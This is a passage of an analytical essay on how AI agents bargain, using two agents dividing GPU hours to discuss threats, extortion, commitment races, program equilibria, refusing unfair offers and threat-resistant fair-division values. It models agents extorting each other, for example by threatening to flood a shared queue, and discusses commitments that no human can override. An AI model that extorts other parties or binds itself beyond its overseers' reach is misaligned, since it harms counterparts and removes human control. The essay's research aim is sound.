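| Flooding the queue unless given 55 hours | Threat | Extortion if the default is 50/50; no threat if it is 20/20 | Threat | Threat |
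| Refusing 60–40 and holding out for 50 | Threat | No threat if the default is 50/50 or 20/20 | Threat, if B cares only about hours | No threat |
| Leaving for a cheaper provider | No threat | No threat | Warning | No threat |
| Binding oneself in advance to demand 60 | Threat | Extortion if the default is 50/50; no threat if it is 20/20 | Threat | Threat |

All four definitions give the same answer for leaving. They also give the same answer for flooding, except that the answer in the second column depends on the default. If B gives in to the threat of a flood, it gets 45 hours, which is more than the 20 it would get with no deal but less than the 50 it would otherwise have received. With a default of 20/20, giving in is no worse for B than the default, so the second column's definition doesn't count even flooding the queue as a threat. A definition that leaves out flooding is not much use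 here, so the tree needs a default of 50/50.

When the default is the fair division, however, the tree gives the same results as the fairness definition, because surrendering is worse than the default only if the demand exceeds a fair share. The tree therefore has the same difficulty with an agent that floods the queue to get 50 hours.

The simpler definition in *Factors of extortion scenarios* uses a default in which each agent gets 20 hours. Flooding would leave B with none, while the refusal and the binding contract would each leave the other agent with its default 20. Flooding is therefore extortion and the other two are not, whatever the size of the demand. The drawback is that this definition treats A's contract as no worse than B's refusal.

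The dispute is thus partly about two separate features of a demand: whether the agent would take something away or merely withhold its agreement, and whether it asks for more than its share. Flooding to get 55 hours is objectionable on both counts, and refusing 40 in order to get 50 is objectionable on neither. The hard cases are flooding to get 50, which is objectionable only because it takes something away, and binding oneself to demand 60, which is objectionable only because it asks for more than one's share.

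### Choosing the default

The choice between 20/20 and 50/50 has come up in court. In 1849 three whaling ships came upon a fourth that had run onto rocks in the Arctic just before winter, and they bought its whale oil for very little. The buyers later argued that the stranded ship's owners had lost nothing, because without the sale none of the oil would have been saved. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Post v. Jones*, as Elhauge describes. Salvage law already set a price for such rescues, and the rescuers would still have made a large profit at that price. Elhauge therefore thinks the sale should be compared with a rescue at the legal price, because that is what would have happened if the buyers had been unable to threaten to leave the oil behind.

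Like the stranded ship, B is better off with 45 hours than with no deal, but worse off than it would have been without the threat. Elhauge stresses, however, that the result in the ship case depended on having a known price for comparison. The 100 GPU hours have no such benchmark unless both agents accept a rule for dividing them.

Without an agreed default, each side can choose one that suits it. Suppose A and B split the previous month's hours 60–40. If A treats that split as the default, B's demand for 50 meets all four conditions of the tree. A loses 10 hours if it gives in and 40 if B walks away, while B loses 20 by carrying out its threat and gains 10 if it succeeds. B's fair demand then counts as extortion because of how the agents divided the hours last month. Employers and unions have the same argument over pay cuts when the union appeals to established pay levels and the employer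 to the need to stay profitable. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans assumed that Cuba would have no nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union assumed that any country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey.

Negotiators may also try to change the default during the talks. If A says that its owner has already scheduled the flood and that A can stop it only if B offers something in return, A is presenting the flood as the default and itself as B's helper. It is also not always clear that an outcome can serve as the default just because it would happen if talks broke down. If one traveller has all the water and another all the food, both will die unless they trade. Neither would ever choose that outcome, so it seems odd to treat every deal that keeps them alive as a gain for both.

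*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the default might be what an agent would do if it were simply maximising its own utility. This gives the expected answer for the flood, since A would wait and leave B its 20 hours. But a B that maximised its own hours would accept an offer of 40. Refusing would leave A with 20 hours instead of 60, so the refusal would count as extortion. In a similar counterexample from the essay, a pure egoist would not help a stranger in an emergency, so a law that punishes people for failing to help would be extortion, although most people benefit from it.

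The essay therefore considers whether the average agent is better off in a world where the practice exists. Giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, while a successful trade encourages more trade. This shifts attention from the single act to its effects on future behaviour. It favours B's refusal if refusals lead to better offers, but that is an empirical matter, and a refusal that fails still wastes 60 of the 100 hours. (A flood wastes 90.)

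Having a default may matter more than which one the parties choose. Once they know it, they can plan around it, as whalers could plan around the salvage price. The operator of a cluster could publish a standard division of hours and forbid agents to interfere with one another's minimum. The agents might still consider the division unfair, but they would find it harder to dispute who was threatening whom.

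### Threatening to do nothing

In *Passive threats among agents in state oriented domains*, Weinberger and Rosenschein (2004) studied pairs of automated agents that each want to bring the world into a certain state and can often do so with less effort by cooperating. Earlier models of threats between such agents needed extra assumptions about the setting. Weinberger and Rosenschein instead let an agent threaten to remain passive, that is, to ignore opportunities to cooperate and force both agents to reach their goals separately, one after the other. They found that this possibility split the four known types of encounter into further types.

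Suppose A and B both need the same data prepared, which takes 10 hours. They could do it once and share the result, but B says it will work alone unless A puts in 7 of the 10 hours. If A refuses, each agent spends 10 hours. This is a threat in the textbook sense, since working alone would take each agent 5 hours more than sharing the work equally. But if the default is that each works alone, B's carrying out the threat leaves A no worse off than the default.

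B's refusal of 40 GPU hours is a passive threat of the same kind. But passive threats can be harmful. Elhauge imagines an emergency room doctor who refuses to treat Bill Gates unless he promises her $1 billion. She threatens only to do nothing, but the threat is contrived because she would gladly have treated him at her usual rate, and his promise is therefore unenforceable. The whaling ships example also has a usual rate for comparison.

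### Threats, warnings and announcements

The threats so far have all been explicit, but threats in conversation often are not. Schiller distinguishes conditional threats ("your money or your life"), categorical threats that state only what the speaker will do, and covert threats, in which the speaker hints at the harm. A might say "I will flood the queue unless I get 55 hours", or "I am going to flood the queue", or remark that the queue has been unreliable lately and that it would be a pity if B lost its jobs. The last version lets A deny that it made a threat. An observer who searched the agents' messages for conditional demands would find only the first.

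Schiller defines a threat as a move in a game that aims to make the other player accept that the game has changed, so that their preferred action is now likely to bring retaliation. A warning also tells the listener about bad consequences, but those consequences are already part of the listener's situation. For example, telling a friend that a rope bridge will break if they step onto it is a warning. This is why a third party can usually only warn. If a monitoring agent tells B that A floods the queue after every refusal, B learns as much as it would from A's own announcement, but the monitor can't control whether A floods the queue.

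The distinction between threats and warnings is less clear when speakers describe their own future behaviour. In a variant of the bridge case, the speaker believes that he will push his friend off if the friend tries to cross, and says so. Schiller doesn't settle whether this is a threat or a warning. The speaker may be reporting a fact about himself, but unlike the bridge, he still has a choice. An informal poll about the sign "Trespassers will be shot" also produced mixed opinions.

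B's statement that it rejects every offer under 50 hours raises the same doubt. The statement is a threat if both agents had assumed that B would take anything above 20 hours, because B is then trying to change the game. If B's owner published the rule long ago and A should have known it, B is describing the game they were already playing. What the agents mutually accept about the game therefore serves as the default, and they can disagree about it in the same way. Schiller's account is about what threats aim at and does not give full conditions for when an utterance counts as one.

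## Commitments that software agents can make

Suppose B's owner publishes a rule that B rejects every offer under 50 hours. A has reason to believe the rule only if B will still follow it when an offer of 40 hours arrives. People bind themselves with contracts, forfeits and instructions to representatives. Software might allow stronger commitments, because its owner can copy it, rewrite it and let others inspect it. However, much of the theory assumes abilities that are still hypothetical.

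### What exists and what is assumed

The most conventional device is a forfeit written as code. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) describes agents that commit to destroying something of their own if they depart from a recommended strategy, where the loss exceeds what they could gain by departing. B's contract to forfeit 30 hours if it accepts fewer than 50 could take this form. Decentralised cryptographic systems can already enforce such commitments, although *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that they introduce security risks. The forfeit also binds B only if the code can verify what B has accepted. If the agents could settle for 45 hours and report 50, B would not lose the 30 hours.

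B could instead hand the negotiation to a subagent, a second program that works under written instructions, and let A read the instructions. This is easy to set up because language-model agents already take instructions in plain text. B would find it harder to assure A that the subagent is using those instructions and will obey them, and that B will not replace the subagent if the talks go badly.

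If A could read B's program, it could work out B's behaviour for itself. That is feasible for a short piece of ordinary code, but a neural network's behaviour depends on a very large number of weights, and A would need interpretability tools (methods for inferring what a network will do from its internals) to make sense of them. DiGiovanni lists such tools among the capabilities that AI systems might develop. *Conditional Recall* (2025) warns that even if the code is readable, an agent may be able to change it after the inspection. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) doubts that it is practical for agents to reveal their source code at all. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that mutual transparency of this kind had yet to find practical applications.

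Other devices change the agent itself. B's developer could train it further until it dislikes unequal splits enough to prefer refusing 40. B could also hand the negotiation to a successor trained to follow a particular rule. Developers can already retrain a model, but they cannot easily prove to a rival that the training had exactly the intended effect. Hammond and colleagues suggest that an AI system could also commit to erasing private information, whereas people cannot reliably make themselves forget.

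*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes unconditional commitments that an agent makes alone as the most accessible kind, because the agent only has to change its own options or incentives. Commitments that depend on what others do can achieve more, but are typically much harder to construct. The first tools are therefore likely to be better suited to demands such as "60 hours or nothing" than to conditional offers such as "50 hours if you also accept 50".

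### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents able to bind themselves may rush to commit before they have thought enough. He had in mind agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it worries enough about its reputation, because resisting would leave it worse off. When two of these agents bargain, the one that commits first has a large advantage. If A binds itself to demand 60 hours and B learns of this while still free to choose, B takes the remaining 40.

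Which agent in effect moves first depends on what each knows when it decides, and this may differ from the order in which they act. If B correctly predicts A's commitment and gives way, B has in effect moved second, even if A binds itself a week later. Thinking harder about a rival can thus weaken an agent's position. Yet an agent that commits early knows less about the world and about the other side. Kokotajlo compares this tradeoff to the centipede game, in which two players do better the longer they both keep the game going, but each would like to end it just before the other does.

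In his example of a disaster, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, but one counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the GPU case, when B's job can use at most 60 hours, A may have committed to demanding the 56 hours it gets under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and B the 50 it gets under the Nash solution. Their demands total 106 hours, six more than are available, and each treats the other's demand as bullying, though neither set out to exploit the other. The dispute over those six hours then wastes 60 hours, or all 100 if both agents punish by flooding the queue.

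Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo gives reasons why they might be more common among AI systems. People can seldom bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its code. Others might also find its commitments easier to believe, and some systems may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. These are conjectures about systems that did not exist when he wrote, and he says he is not certain the problem is a big one.

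### When both agents bind themselves in secret

When two agents race to commit first, they still reach an agreement if the slower one sees what the faster one has done. Suppose instead that each agent must decide whether to bind itself to demanding 60 hours without knowing what the other has done. If only one binds itself, the other accepts the remaining 40 hours. If neither does, they split the hours equally. If both do, they fail to agree and the scheduler gives them 20 hours each. The table lists A's hours first.

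| | B binds itself | B stays free |
|---|---|---|
| A binds itself | 20/20 | 60/40 |
| A stays free | 40/60 | 50/50 |

The game is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. An agent does better to bind itself if the other stays free (60 hours rather than 50) and to stay free if the other is bound (40 rather than 20). The game therefore has two equilibria in which exactly one agent binds itself. Because the agents are in identical positions, there is no basis within the game for choosing which one should do so.

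In a third equilibrium, each agent binds itself with some probability q. Binding then brings an agent 20q + 60(1 − q) hours on average, which is 60 − 40q. Staying free brings 40q + 50(1 − q), which is 50 − 10q. An agent will leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally good:

60 − 40q = 50 − 10q, so q = 1/3.

Both agents are bound in one case in nine (1/3 × 1/3), and bargaining then fails. Each agent expects 46.7 hours, compared with 50 if neither could bind itself. The ability to bind itself helps an agent when the other lacks it, but leaves both worse off when both have it.

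If the agents can bind themselves to demanding 65 hours instead of 60, each does so half the time, bargaining fails one time in four, and each expects only 42.5 hours. Agents have more reason to bind themselves because the larger demand gains more from a free opponent and leaves less for an agent that stays free. A harsher breakdown has the opposite effect. If two agents bound to 60 got nothing instead of 20 hours each, each would bind itself only one time in five. Bargaining would then fail only one time in 25, and each agent would expect 48 hours.

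The calculation assumes that each agent correctly estimates how likely the other is to bind itself. Suppose both put that chance at one in five, and the breakdown still leaves each with 20 hours. Binding then seems to be worth 52 hours and staying free 48, so both bind themselves and get 20. The failure comes from their mistaken estimates, since each agent chose correctly given what it believed.

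### Programs that read each other

Conditional commitments can prevent some of these collisions. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), two programmers must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both share, but each does best by keeping their own space private while the other shares, so neither shares in an ordinary one-off game of this kind, known as the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz lets the programmers submit programs that can read each other as text files. Both submit the same program, which shares only if the other program is identical to it, so both share.

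The two programs' texts match, so both share. If one programmer submits a different program, the other program refuses to share. That programmer then gets at most what they would get if neither shared, which is less than they get when both share. Neither programmer can gain by switching programs, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. It lets the parties cooperate in a game they play only once, with no reputation to protect.

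A and B could use the same device. Each submits a program that takes 50 hours if the other's program has identical text and otherwise rejects every division. If A instead submits a program that demands 60 hours, it gets the scheduler's 20, so the equal split is a program equilibrium. A 75–25 split can also be a program equilibrium if the shared program assigns 75 hours to A and 25 to B and rejects every division when the texts differ, because B still prefers 25 hours to 20.

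Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any outcome the players' strategies can produce, provided that each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. If the agents have only the scheduler to fall back on, this includes every division from 20–80 to 80–20. If each agent can flood the queue and so hold the other to zero, it includes even 100–0. The two programmers want the same outcome and lack only a way to reach it, but A and B want different outcomes, and using programs that can read each other does not determine which one they should choose. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, considers this choice the harder problem because greater capability does not obviously solve it.

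Conditional commitments can also be circular. Kalai et al. (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, describe two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. They avoid this problem by making each commitment depend on the other party's commitment rather than on the action that results from it. In a divorce, for example, a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, while a tough lawyer is always aggressive. Each spouse makes a conditional commitment by choosing a lawyer, and each pair of choices has a definite result. If both choose flexible lawyers, they reach a cooperative settlement.

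Their commitment folk theorem is named after a similar result for repeated games. It shows that, in any two-player game, a suitable set of such devices can support every feasible outcome that leaves neither player below the minimum it could secure alone. This includes outcomes that depend on a joint lottery. For example, if the cluster could give its 100 hours to only one job, the agents could draw lots for them. Tennenholtz's programs cannot do this because they randomise separately. Players also remain free to use no device. The theorem establishes what is mathematically possible, but Kalai and colleagues caution that their devices may not be natural in real life.

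If programs decide whether to cooperate by comparing their texts, one extra blank line would make two cooperative programs treat each other as hostile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Programs that behave alike then receive the same treatment, even if their code differs.

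Inspecting an agent's program may also fail to reveal what the agent has learned. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* considers two cars that inspect each other's programs at a crossing and then follow a shared signal. A car that has somehow learned to misread the signal in its own favour does better than one that reads it correctly. The other car would detect this only if the misreading showed up in the program it inspects.

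Both folk theorems assume that the players know each other's payoffs, but A may not know that B has a backup worth 30 hours. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds devices that disclose private information only under certain conditions. With such a device, B could reveal its backup only to a program that is bound not to exploit the disclosure. The paper proves another folk theorem for this setting and gives conditions under which the agents waste nothing.

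### What happens before the programs are known

In Tennenholtz's game, both players choose complete programs at the same time. DiGiovanni's June 2026 model also has agents commit to programs, but lets them do so at different times and in stages. It divides the interaction at T, the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to.

After T, the agents bargain as their programs direct. Each credibly reports what it demands and what it will do if the talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a fight. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. If they lock in incompatible demands, each does what it said it would. One program that DiGiovanni gives as an example demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually concede, and otherwise accepts no less than half. In the GPU case, A could use a similar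 program to get 79 hours if B accepts anything above 20, but would settle for 50 if B refuses anything less than 50.

Before T, an agent can restrict which program it will later use without fully specifying it. B's owner could state in an auditable specification that B treats both sides of a negotiation alike. B then couldn't demand 60 hours merely because it is B, but it could still choose between Nash's rule and another impartial one. B could also bind itself to a general theory of decision-making, or let a successor make the remaining choices. Such partial commitments may influence A early while B continues to learn.

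An agent can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Suppose B wants to run a careful conditional program but cannot yet prove that it will. A might bind itself to demand 60 hours, expecting B to hear of this and settle for 40. A has a reason to do this only if its commitment can influence B, so B may close the channel until it can commit to its own program, and show A that the channel is closed. The risk is that A does the same and both commit without knowing what the other has done, as in the secret game.

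The remaining option is to prepare, by thinking for longer or developing better ways to commit. Each agent has to weigh the benefits of preparing against the chance that the other will commit first.

DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, even one between programs. They choose their commitments while still uncertain about each other, and they may hold inaccurate beliefs or reason differently. In the secret game, the failure rate of one in nine depends on each agent believing there is a 1/3 chance that the other is bound. Without that assumption, they might always fail or never fail, so the model cannot predict how often bargaining breaks down. It does show that an agent may settle much of the outcome before it names a demand.

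The model still assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that neither agent has private information and that only two agents interact at a time, which leaves out explicit incentives to build a reputation. DiGiovanni does not expect doubtful commitments or private information to change which remedies look most promising, such as safe Pareto improvements, but he has not shown this. Full credibility is a large assumption because few of the tools needed to check an AI agent's commitments exist.

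### Can a better decision theory escape the race?

Yudkowsky regards commitment races as a problem for agents that respond foolishly to commitments. If A has bound itself to demand 60 hours, a sensible B will accept 40 slightly less than three times in four. A then averages just under 50 hours, so it would have done better to ask for an equal split. If A can predict this, it has no reason to bind itself, however early it could do so.

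An updateless decision theory is one way to justify such a response. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned the facts of the case. Once A is bound, B does better by giving in and taking 40 hours than by ending up with 20. But B follows the policy that would have served it best when A was still deciding what to demand, and a policy of always giving in would have invited the demand. On this view, B can hold firm without a contract because its way of deciding already commits it to do so.

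Kokotajlo agrees that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle these cases well, but he is less sure that people will build such agents. Developers might rely on textbook theories that tell an agent to make the best reply to whatever it faces, or a system might pick up that habit early in its development. He has also suggested that there may be no simple decision theory that can cope with many different agents that learn about and modify themselves, although he remains optimistic overall. In his original post, he described becoming updateless as making a whole set of commitments at once, so an agent has an incentive to do it early, before thinking them through. He once resolved to be updateless himself and was later glad that he could not bind himself to anything.

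DiGiovanni's objection applies even to highly capable agents. He grants that an updateless agent could correct a careless commitment, such as one it made only because it overlooked another impartial rule. But two updateless agents also avoid reacting to each other's demands, because doing so would weaken their position. They are then back in a simultaneous game of Chicken, where each has an incentive to demand more if it thinks the other will probably yield, and their prior beliefs about who will yield may differ.

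He makes a related point about the policy of demanding a fair share and rejecting unfair offers more often the more unfair they are. This policy prevents conflict if nearly all agents adopt it, or if the others choose their demands in response to it. But B adopts the policy so that A's demands cannot pressure it into giving way, and A may refuse to adapt to B for the same reason. If A is already bound to demand 60 hours and B accepts three times in four, B averages 35 hours, when it could have had 40 by always accepting. Losing those five hours is worthwhile only if B's policy deters enough other agents from binding themselves to such demands.

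Whether it does depends on which agents B meets. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect capable agents to converge on one way of bargaining, since they may have learned against different opponents. An updateless agent must also convince others that it is updateless, which may be hard if it uses new information in most other decisions. Still, he expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because more agents will accept them, and he thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. He and Yudkowsky differ mainly over how much to rely on this, and neither has data on how such agents would behave.

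*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligence could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

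### The same power serves extortion

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is more effective if the attacker can guarantee to restore the files afterwards. A's plan to flood the queue also depends on B believing A's promise to hold off, so a device that made A's promises more reliable would help A extort hours from B. Commitments to cooperate are also risky, since others may exploit an agent that cannot change course.

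Hammond and colleagues also worry about commitments that nobody can stop. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", to deter an attack by guaranteeing a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The system was automatic and largely irrevocable, which left little chance to correct a mistake. Human supervision does not always help. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but decided to trust it.

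They recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions and studying ways for agents to renegotiate commitments when circumstances change. They also suggest giving agents unique identifiers, so that they can earn trust through past conduct instead of binding devices. An agent could still build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the losses from doing so and escape punishment afterwards. Keeping people involved is a harder problem, because some commitments are credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. If A's owner can call off the flood at any time, B has less reason to fear it, and the owner has a reason to give up that control.

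## Fair demands and the refusal of unfair offers

An agent can commit to demanding 79 hours as easily as 50. The other agent needs a response that does not reward excessive demands, but also does not waste the cluster whenever they honestly disagree about what is fair.

### Refusing just often enough

In *planecrash*, children learn to answer unfair offers this way by dividing twelve sweets. *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates the rule for an ultimatum game over $10. If the responder considers $5 each fair and the proposer offers $4, keeping $6, the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it would have done better to offer an equal split. If the proposer tries to keep $7, the responder accepts with a probability somewhat further below 5/7, so the proposer expects to earn even less.

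A responder could also make unfair offers unprofitable by rejecting everything under $5, but it would then get nothing from an offer of $4. Under the probabilistic rule, it would get about $3.33 on average from the same offer. The difference matters most when the proposer has made an honest mistake.

In the GPU case, the scheduler gives A 20 hours even if B refuses, so B has to refuse more often than if A were left with nothing. Let x be the number of hours A demands and p the probability that B accepts. A's demand brings it exactly 50 hours on average when

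p × x + (1 − p) × 20 = 50, so p = 30/(x − 20).

If A demands 60 hours, p is 3/4, and B should accept slightly less often than that. The table ignores this small margin.

| A demands | B accepts with probability | A expects | B expects | Hours wasted on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.86 | 50 | 41.4 | 8.6 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 70 | 0.60 | 50 | 26 | 24 |
| 79 | 0.51 | 50 | 20.5 | 29.5 |

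Each refusal wastes 60 hours, so refusing a 60–40 offer one time in four wastes 15 hours on average. Compared with an equal split, B bears this whole loss, and A loses only the small margin. B can widen the margin by refusing more often, which gives A a stronger reason to offer 50. If B accepted 60–40 only 70 per cent of the time, A would expect 48 hours and B 34.

The same method works for A's threat to flood the queue unless it gets 55 hours. A does not gain from the threat if B gives in slightly less often than eight times out of nine, but B then gets only about 40 hours on average.

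### What the rule requires

When the random draw requires B to refuse, B would still gain 20 hours by accepting, so the rule needs a commitment that A can check. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee of a financial technology company who tried the rule at work. The employee told a manager the probability of staying on after each possible performance rating: 100 per cent for the best, 90 for average, 70 for below average and 50 for being put on an improvement plan. The employee was rated average, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. The manager never saw the roll and declined an offer to make it cryptographically verifiable. B could likewise roll in private, accept 40 hours every time and claim to have been lucky, and A would find out only over many negotiations.

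B also has to know what A stands to lose. If A had a secret backup worth 30 hours, it would average 52.5 hours by demanding 60 when B accepts three times in four, so A would gain from the demand.

One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that always refusing anything under half gives a rational proposer the same reason to make a fair offer, whereas published odds tempt an optimistic proposer to take a chance. That seems right if the proposer is rational and knows the responder's standard. The probabilistic rule does better when an unfair offer arrives anyway. The same reader pointed out that a proposer who has already locked in its offer will not respond to the odds, which is the commitment race problem again.

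Another question was why B should demand only half the hours. The arithmetic also allows B to set its odds of accepting so that A never expects more than 21 hours. B would then accept a 60–40 split only one time in 40, and if A simply made its best reply, it would offer B 79 hours. A reader replied that an ideal agent would treat such odds as a threat and respond in kind. The method thus enforces whatever standard of fairness B chooses, whether or not that standard is fair.

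### When both sides are sincere

Suppose again that B's job can use at most 60 hours. A sincerely follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives it 56 hours, while B follows Nash's rule, which gives each agent 50. Each refuses offers it considers unfair just often enough that the other gains nothing by making them. If A offers 44 hours, B accepts five times in six. A then expects 50 hours and B expects 40, so 10 are wasted on average. If B makes the offer and claims 50 hours, which A considers six too many, A accepts four times in five. Both then expect 44 hours, and 12 are wasted on average.

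Neither agent is being unreasonable. Among rules that meet the usual basic conditions, only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule ensures that better options for one party never reduce that party's share. Nash's rule ignores divisions that the parties would not have chosen, and critics find this baffling because parties can use extreme options to bargain. For example, B could offer to give up its claim to 80 hours if A gave up its own. But ignoring these divisions also makes the answer less sensitive to how someone describes the problem. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, B would gain six hours by pretending that its job could use 80.

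Agents can handle such a disagreement with less waste than a lottery causes. Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 that an agent accept an unfair bargain only if the other side ends up with less than the agent considers fair for it. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises this by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. In the simplest version of the proposal, each agent gets what the other thinks it deserves, so A would get 50 hours, B would get 44, and six would stand idle, fewer than under either lottery. The agents need a way to leave hours idle on purpose, and both have to tolerate seeing them go unused.

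Stastny and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, argue that learning methods that produce cooperation when there is one obvious cooperative outcome can fail when there are several and each side favours a different one. They propose policies that can follow more than one norm. With such a policy, B might accept 44 hours from an agent that consistently applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. But an agent that adapts to others' norms gives those others a reason to profess whichever norms suit them, and Stastny and colleagues find that this tradeoff between cooperating widely and resisting exploitation persists.

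In *planecrash*, the children keep playing until they converge on a shared idea of fairness and refusals become rare. They can safely adjust their standards because they trust each other's motives. If an agent among strangers lowered its standard after every refusal, it would encourage them to keep refusing. If it never adjusts, the loss depends on how far apart the standards are. The difference of six hours leads to a loss of 10 or 12, but the standards could be much further apart in negotiations over many things at once.

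### Does the fair share reward threats?

Even a shared standard of fairness will not protect B if threats affect the shares it prescribes. Under Nash's 1953 formula, A's share is 55 hours when only A can commit to flooding the queue. If B used that formula as its standard of fairness, it would accept 45 hours every time.

The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, has the same weakness. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai defined it for games in which the players can give each other something they value equally, such as money or, here, GPU hours. They split any two-player game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive half of their combined payoff. In the competitive part, one player receives half the difference between their payoffs and the other loses the same amount. Each player's CoCo value is the highest payoff available in the cooperative part plus the player's payoff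 in the competitive part when both play it optimally.

Suppose two hot-dog sellers, Alice and Bob, can each work at a beach or an airport. Alone at the beach, Alice would earn $200 and Bob $100. Each would earn half as much alone at the airport, and sharing a location halves both sellers' takings. Their highest total is $250, with Alice at the beach and Bob at the airport, so the cooperative part gives each $125. If they compete, both go to the beach, where Alice earns $50 more than Bob, so the competitive part moves $25 from him to her. Alice ends up with $150 and Bob with $100. Bob earns only $50 at the airport, so Alice pays him the other $50. He gets this payment because he could go to the beach and halve her takings.

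The cooperative part of the CoCo value gives each agent 50 of the GPU hours. If only A can flood the queue, A ends a fight 10 hours ahead, which again makes the division 55–45. If A could instead destroy 30 hours of B's other work without losing anything itself, the CoCo value would give A 65 hours and B 35. Each further hour of damage that A could do gains it another half hour, so A has a reason to invest in the ability to do damage it never intends to do.

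### The ROSE value

The ROSE value is meant to remove this incentive. In a first example, only B chooses a schedule, and A can only transfer hours to B. One schedule gives B 60 hours and A 10, and the other gives each of them 50. Without a transfer, B would choose the first. Under the ROSE value, A gives B just over 10 hours to choose the second, so B ends up with about 60 hours and A with about 40. The CoCo value instead starts from B's 50-hour advantage under the first schedule and gives B 75 hours.

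Suppose B now finds a third schedule, which gives it 58 hours and wipes out 30 hours' worth of A's earlier work. The CoCo value rises to 94 hours for B and leaves A with 6. The ROSE value does not change, because B would never choose the third schedule for its own sake. In this simple case, one can prove that no other rule meets five conditions:

- Each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself.
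- Options that duplicate others make no difference.
- The players leave no gains unused.
- B never loses by having more options.
- A weapon that B can use at no cost does not affect the result.

When both players have decisions to make, the ROSE value averages two imaginary games, one for each order of play. Whoever goes first picks an action, expecting the other to respond in its own interest. It pays the other just enough to respond in the way that is best for both together, and keeps the rest. The second player then proposes the best joint plan overall, guarantees the first player the amount it could have extracted, and keeps whatever remains. If T is the largest total the players can reach, and S₁ and S₂ are the amounts that each could extract by going first, player 1 gets

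T/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2.

In the GPU case, T is 100. If A goes first, it could demand 80 hours, because B would rather take the scheduler's 20 hours than accept less. B could do the same, so each gets 50. But if B's job can use at most 60 hours, B can get only 60 by going first, while A can still get 80, and the division becomes 60–40. This gives A more than either of the other two rules does, so the rule, which was designed to resist threats, also produces a third candidate for the fair division.

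An obvious extension to more than two players treats each possible coalition and its opponents as two big players, then gives each member its average contribution over all the orders in which the coalition could form (the Shapley value). This fails in an example where the residents of a house share it with a bomb, which is treated as a player and loses one dollar's worth of value if it does not explode. The method assigns the bomb almost minus one dollar, so it explodes to get zero instead. The final definition, called Random-Order Surplus Extraction, avoids this by placing all the players in a random order and letting each extract gains from those behind it. It guarantees every player at least what it could secure alone.

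### What threat resistance covers

The main theorem states that nobody's ROSE value changes if every player is given buttons that destroy other players' value, however powerful the buttons are, provided that players can press them without reducing their own value and can combine them with any other move. If A destroys 30 hours' worth of B's work, the total that the two can reach falls by 30, and so does what B would get by acting only in its own interest. A can extract only the difference between these two amounts, which stays the same.

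The proof depends on the damage being unconditional. A's threat to flood the queue is conditional, since A would flood it only if B refused. With this threat, A could demand all 100 hours if it went first, because refusing would leave B with nothing, and it would still get 20 if it went second. The average is 60 hours, 10 more than A gets without the threat and five more than the CoCo value gives it. If the flood also destroyed 60 hours' worth of B's other work, the CoCo value would give A 85 hours, but the ROSE value would stay at 60, because A can never extract more than the whole cluster. Under the ROSE value, the gain from a conditional threat therefore depends on what the threatener could obtain by it, not on how much harm it would do.

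The value's inventor has since reported a candidate that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but it still needs much work. Another gap is that when the parties cannot pay each other, a single bargaining problem may have several ROSE solutions, so they must bargain over which one to use.

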